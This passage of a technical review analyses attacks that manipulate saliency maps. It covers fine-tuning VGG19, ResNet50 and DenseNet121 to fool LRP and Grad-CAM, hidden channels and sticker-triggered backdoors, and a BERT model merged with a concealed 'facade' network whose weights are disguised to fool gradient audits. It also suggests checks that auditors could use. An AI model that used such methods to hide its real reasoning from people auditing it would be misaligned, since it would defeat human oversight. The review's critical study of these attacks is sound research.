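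The weak point is the condition on noisy inputs, because a manipulator has to preserve the output only on clean photographs, and noise pushes an image off the manifold, where the output can differ. The bank's classifier is linear, so SmoothGrad returns its doctored gradient unchanged. SmoothGrad therefore protects against sharp edits but not broad ones. By the same reasoning, transfer from SmoothGrad to the plain gradient should be stronger than the reverse. To change SmoothGrad's average, the manipulator must change the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of the image, and only a contrived edit would leave the gradient at the image itself unchanged.

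### Predicted transfer

The predictions in the table come from the arguments above, not from any of the papers. "Can be zero" means that some edit changes the target method's map and leaves the other unchanged. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning favors that edit, and fine-tuning may adjust every layer at once, so measured transfer rates can be higher.

| Target method | Method examined | Predicted transfer |
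|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | LRP epsilon in every layer | Complete in ReLU networks, in both directions |
| Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Strong, but faint where pixel values are near zero |
| Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | From almost none to strong, depending on how far the edit reaches from the data |
| Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Likely, but not guaranteed |
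| Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Weak for sharp edits, strong for broad ones |
| SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Strong |
| Grad-CAM | LRP read at the same layer, epsilon rule above | Complete up to the final ReLU if the network averages its feature maps before one linear layer; otherwise partial |
| Grad-CAM | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Can be zero |
| Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Can be zero |
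| Guided Backprop, LRP z-plus | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Can be zero |
| Plain gradient | Guided Backprop, LRP z-plus | Can be zero |

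## Fine-tuning image classifiers to change one map

The formulas show which edits could change one map and leave another unchanged, but not which of those edits fine-tuning makes. Heo and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning large image classifiers to distort one attribution method's map, then examining each resulting network with that method and others.

### The networks and the maps

The classifiers were VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, all pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG19 ends in three fully connected layers, while ResNet50 and DenseNet121 average their last feature maps before a single linear layer.

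Heo and colleagues targeted two methods, LRP and Grad-CAM, with four manipulations: location, top-k and centre-mass fooling, and swapping the elephant and firetruck maps. This made eight altered versions of each classifier, 24 networks in all. They explain in their appendix that each training step calculates the map as part of the forward pass, even where that calculation is itself a backpropagation, as in Grad-CAM. Gradient descent then differentiates through the whole calculation to find how each weight affects the map. They chose the learning rate and the penalty's weight λ separately for each network, with λ ranging from 0.25 to 15.

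Most of the LRP maps are late-layer maps, which stop at the last convolutional layer or block. Heo and colleagues found these easier to manipulate than pixel-level LRP maps. They also computed the plain gradient at the same layer or block, but only to check for transfer, because its maps were too noisy to use as a target. For the three uninformative-map manipulations, they scored only Grad-CAM, late-layer LRP and the late-layer gradient. They show pixel-level LRP maps of the same networks, in which the true object has low or negative relevance, but report success rates for pixel-level LRP only for the swap.

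### The fooling success rate

The fooling success rate, or FSR, is the share of test images on which a map passes a preset threshold. Each manipulation has its own score and its own threshold:

| Manipulation | Score for one image | Fooled if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mean squared distance between the map and the frame | 0 to 0.2 |
| Top-k | Sum of the absolute scores left on the old map's top pixels | 0 to 0.3 |
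| Centre-mass | Distance between the old and new centres of mass, divided by the image diagonal | 0.1 to 1 |
| Swap | Similarity to the other class's old map minus similarity to the class's own old map | 0.5 to 2 |

Similarity in the last row means Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores in two maps but not their size. Heo and colleagues set the thresholds by watching the maps change during fine-tuning and noting the score at which the distortion looked convincing. They describe these thresholds as conservative.

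They report no FSR for the original networks, but for two of the manipulations it follows from the definition. An unmodified network's centre of mass has not moved, so its centre-mass rate is zero. Its map for a class correlates perfectly with itself, so its swap score cannot be above zero. A network fine-tuned for just as long without the penalty would be a more informative control, since any further training shifts the maps a little. The centre-mass threshold, a tenth of the image diagonal, is low enough for this to matter. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, it is about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in the 7-by-7 grid of ResNet50's last feature maps.

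The location score compares the new map with the frame and ignores the old map, so a method that favoured the border before any manipulation would count as fooled. The map would have to favour it quite strongly, though. The frame $m$ covers 24/49 of the picture, so its variance is about 0.25, which is also the smallest distance that a uniform map can reach. For a map $h$ whose correlation with the frame is $\rho$, the mean squared distance is at least

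$$(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)\approx 0.25\,(1-\rho^2)$$

However it is scaled, a map therefore needs a correlation of about 0.45 or more with the frame to get below 0.2. Blank maps don't get below 0.2, and neither does noise that is no stronger at the border than elsewhere.

The top-k score depends on the map's scale, so dividing a whole map by ten divides its score by ten. Heo and colleagues do not state how they scale the maps before scoring them. If the largest value in each original map is 1, unmodified networks always fail the top-k test, because the brightest pixel alone exceeds the 0.3 limit.

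The highest possible swap score depends on how similar the original maps are. If the original maps for elephant and firetruck have a rank correlation of $r$, a perfect exchange scores $1-r$. With $r$ above 0.5, a perfect exchange would count as a failure in the FSR, and with $r$ above 0.875, no map could pass. A rate near zero can therefore mean that the manipulation failed to swap a method's maps or that the two maps were similar from the start.

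A reviewer of the paper by Heo and colleagues objected that the FSR measures change only indirectly and asked for the rank correlation between the maps before and after the manipulation. This would have been useful because a map can stop highlighting the object without gaining a bright frame, and the location FSR then counts it as not fooled. Low transfer rates therefore show only that the second map did not take on the intended distortion, but an auditor also needs to know whether it changed in other ways.

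### The cost in accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's best guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its five best guesses. On the 50,000 validation images, the original networks' top-1 and top-5 accuracies were 72.4 and 90.9 per cent for VGG19, 76.1 and 92.9 for ResNet50, and 74.4 and 92.0 for DenseNet121. The table shows how many percentage points each accuracy fell after each manipulation, with the top-1 drop first.

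| Manipulation and target method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, LRP | 0.6 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 1.6 | 1.9 / 1.0 |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 0.9 / 0.5 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 0.4 |
| Top-k, LRP | 0.8 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.4 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 0.8 |
| Centre-mass, LRP | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.7 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 1.0 |
| Centre-mass, Grad-CAM | 1.8 / 0.9 | 1.4 / 0.8 | 2.0 / 1.0 |
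| Swap, LRP | 1.1 / 0.6 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Swap, Grad-CAM | 1.2 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 2.7 / 1.6 |

Heo and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy as around 2 points for top-1 and 1 point for top-5. The averages over the 24 networks are 1.6 and 0.8 points, but the top-1 drops range from 0.2 to 3.1 points. A regulator who never saw the original network would have no reason to suspect a ResNet50 with 73 per cent accuracy.

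Accuracy is a fairly loose measure of whether predictions stayed the same, because two networks can have the same accuracy but classify different pictures correctly. In the experiments with the number 42, Anders and colleagues also used a stricter measure, comparing the class probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

### Transfer of the uninformative maps

The next table gives the FSR in per cent on 10,000 randomly chosen validation images. Each cell lists the values for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, in that order.

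| Manipulation | Target method | Grad-CAM | Late-layer LRP | Late-layer gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 0.8 / 42.1 / 35.7 | 87.5 / 83.2 / 26.6 | 66.8 / 81.1 / 88.2 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 / 97.3 / 81.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 92.1 |
| Top-k | LRP | 31.5 / 46.3 / 62.3 | 96.3 / 61.5 / 53.8 | 9.8 / 19.3 / 66.7 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 / 99.9 / 98.3 | 30.9 / 5.3 / 1.9 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 3.7 |
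| Centre-mass | LRP | 49.9 / 66.4 / 66.8 | 99.9 / 63.3 / 51.9 | 15.4 / 50.3 / 28.8 |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 / 67.3 / 72.7 | 66.3 / 0.8 / 21.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 29.2 |

The direct attacks fooled the target method's own map on more than half of the images in every case except location fooling of LRP on DenseNet121, where the rate was 26.6 per cent.

Transfer was much less regular. When Heo and colleagues targeted LRP with location fooling, the bright frame also appeared in Grad-CAM maps on 42.1 per cent of the images for ResNet50 and 35.7 per cent for DenseNet121, but on only 0.8 per cent for VGG19. When they targeted Grad-CAM, the frame appeared in late-layer LRP maps on 5.8 per cent of the images for VGG19 and on less than 1 per cent for the other two models.

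Heo and colleagues conclude that manipulating LRP usually affects Grad-CAM and the gradient, while manipulating Grad-CAM has less effect on the other methods. This asymmetry also depends on the network. Between LRP and Grad-CAM, it holds for ResNet50 and DenseNet121 but not for VGG19. In VGG19, the rates for top-k fooling are nearly equal in the two directions (31.5 and 30.9 per cent), and for the other two manipulations, transfer from Grad-CAM to LRP is larger than the reverse.

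Heo and colleagues also remark that top-k fooling and VGG19 seem to show more transfer than the rest, but the rates do not support this. Averaged over all methods that were not the target, transfer is 23 per cent for VGG19, 26 for ResNet50 and 41 for DenseNet121. The same average is 23 per cent for top-k fooling, 34 for location and 33 for centre-mass. These averages are crude because the thresholds differ, and Heo and colleagues advise comparing rates only within one network and one manipulation.

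### Where the maps stop

On VGG19, late-layer LRP differs from Grad-CAM mainly because it doesn't average the gradient over positions, if only epsilon-rule layers lie above the map. There is some doubt about that condition because, in the notation of the appendix by Heo and colleagues, a layer's map gives the relevance of its *inputs*, so the layers above the map would include one convolution under the alpha-beta rule.

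Grad-CAM uses only the average of the gradient over all positions, which may explain the 0.8 per cent for Grad-CAM on VGG19. In the same network, the frame appeared in the late-layer gradient on 66.8 per cent of the images. Fully connected layers can raise the gradient at the border and lower it in the middle while hardly changing the average. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, since Heo and colleagues do not report the averaged gradients.

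In ResNet50, the gradient at the last feature maps is the same in every cell, so a gradient map computed there would be uniform and could never pass the location test for being fooled. Yet 81.1 per cent of ResNet50's gradient maps passed. Heo and colleagues must therefore have computed them at an earlier layer, at least below the last ReLU. If there are convolutions above that layer, the alpha-beta rule applies to them, and ResNet50's late-layer LRP maps are not simply activation times gradient.

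In all three networks, the transfer rates compare maps from the top of the network, so they don't show what happens to a plain gradient at the pixels, the usual form of that method. The tables omit Guided Backprop, DeconvNet and Integrated Gradients. The same reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper asked what the results for late-layer LRP imply for the original method. Late-layer relevance determines relevance at the pixels, so a distortion in the late layer should carry down, but the rules in between can blur or redirect it.

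### How an untargeted map can score higher than the target

On DenseNet121, location fooling aimed at LRP fooled LRP on 26.6 per cent of the images and the late-layer gradient on 88.2 per cent. It seems odd that the untargeted method was fooled more often than the targeted one, and Heo and colleagues do not comment on it.

This may be partly because DenseNet121's gradient maps already favoured the border before any fine-tuning. When Grad-CAM was the target, the gradient maps' location FSR was about the same, 92.1 per cent, although late-layer LRP hardly changed. The corresponding rate on the other two networks was 0.0. The top-k results also support this explanation, because the top-k score depends on the original map. Top-k fooling aimed at Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 fooled the gradient on only 3.7 per cent of the images, so fine-tuning against Grad-CAM can leave this network's gradient maps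 largely unchanged. Measuring the location FSR of the original DenseNet121 would show whether its gradient maps already favoured the border.

The threshold can also produce such a reversal without any head start. Suppose, for simplicity, that LRP is activation times gradient on a 7-by-7 grid, and that fine-tuning has turned the gradient into a perfect frame, 1 in the 24 border cells and 0 in the 25 inner ones. Real photographs do not activate all border cells equally. If the activation is 1 in eight of them and 0.2 in the other sixteen, the LRP map has a squared error of 0.64 in each of the sixteen, and its score is

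$$\frac{16\times 0.64}{49}\approx 0.21$$

The gradient passes with a score of 0 and LRP narrowly fails, although neither map shows anything on the object. The FSR measures the share of images that pass a threshold, not how far a map has moved, so at a rate of 26.6 per cent the map could still have changed a lot on most of the other images.

### Swapping the elephant and the firetruck

For the swap, Heo and colleagues built 1,300 composite pictures, trained on 1,100 and kept 200 for testing. The table gives the FSR on those 200 as a percentage and includes pixel-level LRP. Each cell lists the values for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

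| Target method | Map for | Grad-CAM | Late-layer LRP | Pixel-level LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Elephant | 96.5 / 90.5 / 0.0 | 94.5 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 10.7 / 0.0 |
| LRP | Firetruck | 96.5 / 75.0 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 31.5 / 0.0 | 96.0 / 24.3 / 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | Elephant | 1.0 / 76.0 / 4.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | Firetruck | 70.0 / 87.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

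The manipulation succeeded most clearly on VGG19 with LRP as the target. All three maps swapped the two classes on about 95 per cent of the pictures, and the LRP map for elephant gave negative relevance to the elephants and positive relevance to the firetrucks. An auditor who checked LRP against Grad-CAM would have got the same wrong answer from both. Pixel-level LRP followed late-layer LRP closely on VGG19 but less closely on ResNet50, where the elephant figures were 10.7 per cent for pixel-level LRP and 34.0 per cent for late-layer LRP.

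With Grad-CAM as the target, the attack fooled LRP on between 0 and 1 per cent of the pictures on all three networks. The VGG19 result is weaker evidence than the other two because the attack only half worked on Grad-CAM itself, and an attack that fails on its own target can't be expected to transfer much to other methods. It fooled Grad-CAM on 70.0 per cent of the pictures for firetruck and on 1.0 per cent for elephant, a figure that appears in both the conference proceedings and the longer version by Heo and colleagues. They mention that some maps spread over both objects instead of changing places, which may explain the low figure. Such a map resembles both old maps about equally, so its swap score is near zero even though it has changed.

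ResNet50 is the better test. The attack on its Grad-CAM maps succeeded for both classes, on 76.0 and 87.5 per cent of the pictures, while the success rate on both kinds of LRP map stayed at 0.0 per cent. The attack lowered top-1 accuracy by only 0.2 points, the smallest loss of all 24 networks. Checking LRP as well would have helped an auditor, at least by showing that the two methods disagreed.

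The attack on LRP fooled ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps far more often than it fooled the LRP maps. The ceiling on the swap score may partly explain this difference. If the original LRP maps for the two classes were more alike than the original Grad-CAM maps, the same degree of exchange would score lower for LRP. Heo and colleagues do not report the correlations between the two classes' original maps.

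Manipulation had little effect on DenseNet121, even with the strongest settings. Its λ was 15, compared with 2 for the other networks, its learning rates for the swap were the highest, and its top-5 accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.6 points. Heo and colleagues think the threshold may be too strict for this network, since some pictures show a partial swap. They also suggest a link with model complexity, because success declined from VGG19 to ResNet50 to DenseNet121. But complexity could mean the number of layers, which rises in that order, or the number of weights, which falls from about 144 million in VGG19 to 8 million in DenseNet121. The three networks differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters.

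The choice of pictures also limits the result. A reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper doubted that pasted composites of a single pair of classes could support a claim about any two objects in one photograph, and suggested collecting real photographs that contain both. Fine-tuning could also have changed what drives the class scores on composites, because the classification loss covers only ordinary ImageNet pictures. If the elephant score on composites came to depend on the firetruck, the new map would be partly correct.

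Heo and colleagues also checked whether the network still recognised elephants and firetrucks, using 50 validation images of each. Most of the accuracies stayed within a few images of the original, but in the VGG19 manipulated against LRP, accuracy on firetrucks fell from 94 to 78 per cent, or from 47 correct images to 39. Heo and colleagues consider the differences small for a sample of this size. That seems right for seven of the eight comparisons with LRP or Grad-CAM across the two classes in VGG19 and DenseNet121, but a loss of eight images in 50 is hard to dismiss in the network with the most complete swap.

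### Shared gradients and the asymmetry

Heo and colleagues attribute transfer to the fact that plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP all depend on derivatives in some form. Two networks can classify the same test images equally well but have differently shaped decision boundaries, so their gradients point in different directions. Fine-tuning selects a boundary whose gradients serve the manipulator's goal, which affects every method that uses those gradients. Heo and colleagues call this a partial explanation and leave the asymmetry for further analysis.

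Shared gradients explain why transfer is possible, but not why manipulating Grad-CAM left the late-layer gradient untouched on VGG19 and ResNet50, where the rates for all three uninformative-map manipulations lie between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent. Grad-CAM uses this gradient more directly than LRP does. How the methods use the gradient matters at least as much as the fact that they all use it.

The asymmetry could simply mean that Grad-CAM is easier to fool. The averages below, calculated from the rates for location, top-k and centre-mass fooling, allow a rough check.

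| Network | Grad-CAM, attacked directly | Grad-CAM, when LRP is the target | LRP, attacked directly | LRP, when Grad-CAM is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 88.7 | 27.4 | 94.6 | 34.3 |
| ResNet50 | 88.2 | 51.6 | 69.3 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 84.3 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 8.0 |

LRP was harder to fool on ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the two networks with the asymmetry, and slightly easier on VGG19. But this explains only part of the difference. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's fooling rate under transfer is more than half its rate under direct attack, while LRP's is about one-thirtieth.

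Some of the remaining difference in transfer may arise because one manipulation was stronger than the other. The networks manipulated against LRP lost 1.9 points of top-1 accuracy on average, and those manipulated against Grad-CAM lost 1.3. On ResNet50 the losses were 2.4 and 1.2 points. A larger change to the weights probably has more side effects, and the two directions were never compared at equal strength because their settings were chosen separately. One could test this by fine-tuning both kinds of network to the same loss of accuracy, or to the same FSR on the target, before measuring transfer.

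Network structure may also explain the transfer results. Fine-tuning can alter Grad-CAM through the gradient in inactive cells, which does not affect activation times gradient. An attack on LRP has to change the products in active cells, and in a network that soon averages over positions, this is likely to change Grad-CAM too. VGG19's fully connected layers let LRP change somewhat independently of Grad-CAM, because changes in different cells can cancel in Grad-CAM's average. This would produce weak transfer in both directions on VGG19 and transfer in only one direction on the other networks, roughly as in the table. However, the swap on VGG19 is a reason not to rely on this explanation, because the attack on LRP changed Grad-CAM on 96.5 per cent of the pictures even though fine-tuning could have left Grad-CAM unchanged.

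### Whether the networks changed their reasoning

In the pixel-removal test described earlier, the old map was still the best predictor of which regions mattered to the manipulated network. That test covered one of the 24 networks, the DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps had undergone top-k fooling. The other methods' maps hardly changed in that network. The FSR was 98.3 per cent for Grad-CAM but 1.9 per cent for late-layer LRP and 3.7 per cent for the late-layer gradient. This supports the result of the removal test, because a network that had switched to new evidence should have produced new maps under all three methods.

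The same reasoning makes high transfer harder to interpret. If several methods' maps change together, they may all have been fooled, or the network may really be using other parts of the picture and the maps may be correct. For example, when location fooling was aimed at LRP on ResNet50, the frame appeared in 83.2 per cent of the network's LRP maps, 81.1 per cent of its gradient maps and 42.1 per cent of its Grad-CAM maps. The network also lost 3.1 points of top-1 accuracy, more than any other. A classifier that relied on the border would probably not still be right on 73 per cent of ImageNet, but this one might have come to rely somewhat more on the background. A removal test on this network would have been more informative than the one on DenseNet121.

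A reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper was not persuaded by the original argument that the new maps were wrong. The reviewer suggested that the last feature maps might carry information about the object outside the highlighted area, and that a small amount of attention to the relevant part might be enough for the prediction. The removal curves partly address this objection because they directly measure how pixels affect the prediction.

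### Weight noise, adversarial training and SmoothGrad

If a manipulation depended on precise weight values, small changes to the weights might undo it, and an auditor could use this to detect it. Heo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 with location fooling aimed at LRP. Its accuracy fell at about the same rate as the original model's and the FSR did not change radically, so the noise neither exposed nor removed the manipulation.

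Location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM also succeeded on a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to cause mistakes. The manipulation had little effect on accuracy for either clean or perturbed images. Adversarial training might be expected to restrict the manipulator, because it makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. The evidence is a set of example maps and not a success rate, but it fits the earlier argument that Grad-CAM can be made to show a frame without changing the function the network computes.

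SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19 with location fooling aimed at its plain gradient and tracked the SmoothGrad maps. By the time those maps looked convincingly fooled, the network had lost around 10 points of top-5 accuracy, roughly ten times the usual loss. They conclude that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool than those that use the gradient at one point. A reviewer of the paper called the result very important and took it as evidence that SmoothGrad is the more robust method.

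The direction of the result agrees with the theory, which predicts that SmoothGrad resists sharp edits. The size of the difference is less certain, because the trial used only one network and one manipulation, and success was judged by eye. The trial also lacks the most relevant comparison, the network's accuracy when the plain gradient's map was first fooled. If fooling that map had already lowered accuracy by 8 points, SmoothGrad's averaging would have added little protection.

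The wider claim about methods that combine many gradients is doubtful for Integrated Gradients. Anders and colleagues later made its maps show the number 42 while lowering accuracy by less than one point, about the same loss as for the plain gradient. However, they targeted Integrated Gradients directly and used much smaller images, so the two experiments don't contradict each other outright.

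## Added branches, merged text models and tabular classifiers

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a network, so it is often hard to tell why a saliency map changed when it wasn't the target. The cause is easier to trace in experiments that add a channel to an image classifier, merge a text classifier with a second network, or penalise the gradient with respect to one column in a table of personal data. The text and tabular experiments also cover Integrated Gradients, which is missing from the ImageNet transfer tables.

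### A channel that cancels in the score but not in the map

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked Grad-CAM on VGG-16. They added one channel to the 512 in the last convolutional layer, made its activations much larger than those of the other channels, and connected it so that the class score has a large gradient with respect to it. The new channel then dominates Grad-CAM's weighted sum, so the map shows whatever image the channel contains. They also had to keep the channel from affecting the predictions.

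The simplest version produces a flat map. The new filter has weights of zero and a bias of 100, so the channel equals 100 in every cell on every image. Pooling shrinks the 14-by-14 grid to 7 by 7, and each of the 49 cells feeds every unit of the first fully connected layer with a weight of 100. This adds 100 × 100 × 49 = 490,000 to each unit's pre-activation, which the manipulator cancels by subtracting the same amount from the unit's bias. The class scores don't change, but the channel still dominates the map because subtracting a constant doesn't affect the gradient that Grad-CAM uses.

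A second version puts a fixed picture of a smiley in the channel. The same cancellation works because the manipulator knows the sum of the picture's values in advance. The table gives the results on the ImageNet validation images, including two further versions explained below. The last column gives the distance between the map Grad-CAM returned and the one the manipulator wanted, after scaling each map to a maximum of 1.

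| Map the manipulator wanted | Accuracy (%) | Change in scores | Distance from wanted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 71.592 | – | – |
| Flat | 71.594 | 0.01713 | 0.00513 |
| Smiley | 71.594 | 0.00454 | 0.01079 |
| Random, different for each image | 71.592 | 0.00000 | 0.05932 |
| Triggered by a sticker, images without stickers | 71.592 | 0.00000 | 0.00000 |
| Triggered by a sticker, images with stickers | 69.048 | 0.00000 | 0.00006 |

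The stickers themselves caused the lower accuracy in the last row, since the original network also scored 69.048 per cent on those images.

In theory, the flat and smiley versions do not change the scores. Viering and colleagues attribute the small differences to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. A bias of 490,000 is too large for the usual 16-bit format, so the network probably used 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.03 apart at that size. Such a bias would also stand out to anyone who inspected the weights.

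Viering and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM. Like the bright frame described earlier, the flat and smiley versions leave the function unchanged, so they cannot affect the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. If LRP with the epsilon rule stopped at the last convolutional layer, the new channel would dominate its map as well. If LRP continued to the pixels, the map would stay the same, provided that the denominator includes the bias, because the new channel's filter has zero weights and passes no relevance down.

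### A steep slope with almost no output

Anyone who looks at a few flat maps or smileys will suspect the network. To obtain a map that varies with the image, Viering and colleagues fill the extra channel with the output of a small convolutional network with random weights, multiplied by 10 million. No fixed bias can cancel a channel that keeps changing, so they disconnect it from the fully connected layers and add a separate term to every class score:

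$$G = 0.01\times\big(10{,}000\,s \bmod 1\big)$$

Here $s$ is the sum of the channel's activations, and "mod 1" keeps only the digits after the decimal point. As $s$ grows, $G$ repeatedly climbs from 0 to 0.01 and drops back to 0, but its slope is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 everywhere except at the drops. Grad-CAM sets the random channel's weight using only the slope, so the weight is very large.

The scores changed by even less than the formula allows. A likely reason is that 10,000 × $s$ is so large that a 32-bit number has no room for digits after the decimal point. $G$ would then be exactly zero, but software that computes gradients would still return a slope of 100.

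Viering and colleagues conjecture that this kind of branch could also fool methods based on the gradient at the pixels. The formula supports them, because the slope of $G$ is passed back through the random network and would add a large, meaningless term to the plain gradient. Averaging removes the sine ripple in the earlier discussion of SmoothGrad because the ripple's slope changes sign, but it would not remove this term. The computed slope of $G$ is always 100 because the computation misses the drops. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad should therefore change too. An auditor could detect the problem by adding up the Integrated Gradients scores, because the total would no longer match the change in output from the baseline to the image.

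There is an even simpler check. The branch adds the same amount to the score of every class, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. Grad-CAM applied to that difference would give the extra channel a weight of exactly zero. (Both checks are inferences from the formula, and nobody has reported trying them on these networks.)

The sticker version keeps the branch but replaces the random network with a detector for a small smiley pattern. On ordinary images, the detector outputs zero and Grad-CAM returns the correct map. When the pattern appears, the map highlights the stickers instead of the evidence. An auditor without images of the sticker can't discover this from the maps.

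A later study, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), also used triggers and aimed a different attack at each of three methods. The attacks succeeded fully on Grad-CAM and a propagation-based method, with a dissimilarity of at most 0.006 between the maps and their targets. The plain gradient was harder to fool because its maps consist of isolated bright specks, while the target was a large, continuous square. Each attack targeted its method directly, so the results show how vulnerable each method is but not whether fooling one fools another.

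Viering and colleagues add visible parts to the network in every design except the flat map, which needs only a spare channel. They concede that a practitioner who reads the code or plots the architecture may notice these additions. They also expect that a manipulator could hide similar attacks in the redundant weights of an unmodified architecture. In the same year, Heo and colleagues fooled Grad-CAM by fine-tuning alone.

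### Text classifiers merged with a facade

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) merges two complete networks by adding their outputs. The first is an ordinary classifier, fine-tuned from the transformer language model BERT. The second, called the facade, is a smaller transformer with nearly uniform predictions and large gradients on irrelevant words. The merged network's predictions come from BERT, but its gradients come mostly from the facade.

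Transformers represent each word or word fragment, called a token, by a vector called an embedding. Wang and colleagues score token $i$ by taking the dot product of its embedding $x_i$ with the gradient of the loss, then dividing by the total over all tokens:

$$a_i=\frac{|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_i|}{\sum_j|\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_j|}$$

They call this method "Gradient", although it is a version of gradient times input. The facade's training objective is

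$$-1000\sum_{j\in A}a_j-\mathbb{H}\big(g(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of tokens that should light up and $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the facade's predictions, which is highest when they are uniform. One kind of facade favours the first token of the text. The other favours stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of".

Wang and colleagues write that they optimise for none of the interpretation methods, but this is true only of the merged network, which gets no further training. The facade's objective contains the formula for their Gradient method, so the Gradient results are close to a direct attack, while the effects on SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are by-products.

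A manipulator can hide the facade by interleaving the two networks. Each layer of the merged network holds both sets of weights side by side, with zeros in between so that they don't interact. The merged network is the same size as BERT-large, a standard model, and runs on the same code. Reordering the rows and columns hides the blocks of zeros, and adding a little noise hides the zeros themselves. Preliminary experiments suggested that neither step affected the output.

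The merged networks matched the originals' predictions on 99 per cent of examples in sentiment analysis and 98 per cent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by at most half a point, except in question answering, where the stop-word facade reduced exact matches from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the gradients directly, as Heo and colleagues did for images, but this noticeably reduced accuracy.

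The next table shows the percentage of validation examples in which the highest-scoring token was one that the facade favours, before and after the merger. The biographies task is to tell surgeons from physicians.

| Task | Favoured tokens | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | First token | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Language inference | First token | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
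| Question answering | First token | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Biographies | First token | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Sentiment | Stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Language inference | Stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering | Stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Biographies | Stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

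SmoothGrad moved almost as much as Gradient, while Integrated Gradients hardly moved. The largest rise for Integrated Gradients was 5.7 points, on question answering.

For the biography task, Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the classifier would learn to rely on gender. They merged it with the stop-word facade from the sentiment task, without retraining the facade. After the merger, the score of gendered pronouns under Gradient fell from 15 per cent above that of an average token to 56 per cent below. Under SmoothGrad, it fell from 17 per cent above to 51 per cent below. Under Integrated Gradients, it rose from 43 to 54 per cent above, so an auditor using that method would still have found the bias.

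The facade also distorted the results of input reduction, which uses gradients but doesn't produce a saliency map. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring token as long as the prediction stays the same, so the tokens that remain should be the important ones. In sentiment analysis, stop words made up 21.7 per cent of the remaining tokens before the merger and 61.5 per cent after it. The rise was similar for language inference but only about 4 percentage points for question answering.

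A manipulator probably has more freedom to change a model's gradients on text than on images. Real sentences are isolated points in the embedding space, so preserving the model's predictions on every sentence does not restrict its gradient at any of them. In the theorem by Anders and colleagues, this would correspond to a data manifold of dimension zero.

### Why SmoothGrad moved and Integrated Gradients did not

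The SmoothGrad result seems to conflict with the VGG19 experiment by Heo and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad was hard to fool. The noise SmoothGrad adds may have been too weak here to matter. Wang and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with an LSTM, an older kind of text network that reads words one after another. Gradient and SmoothGrad each picked the first token in 2.06 per cent of the sentences on the original LSTM and in 81.19 per cent on the merged one. If SmoothGrad barely differs from the gradient before the manipulation, it can't be expected to resist the manipulation. The two methods differed slightly more on BERT, but the comparison is still a weak test of whether averaging protects against manipulation.

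Wang and colleagues attribute the resilience of Integrated Gradients to implementation invariance. They argue that the merged network should get a similar map to the original because it makes nearly the same predictions. Implementation invariance can't be the reason, because the plain gradient satisfies it too, and the facade fooled Gradient. The property also applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, and these two agree only on real sentences. They aren't functions of the same input either, because the merged network has longer embeddings, with separate coordinates for the facade.

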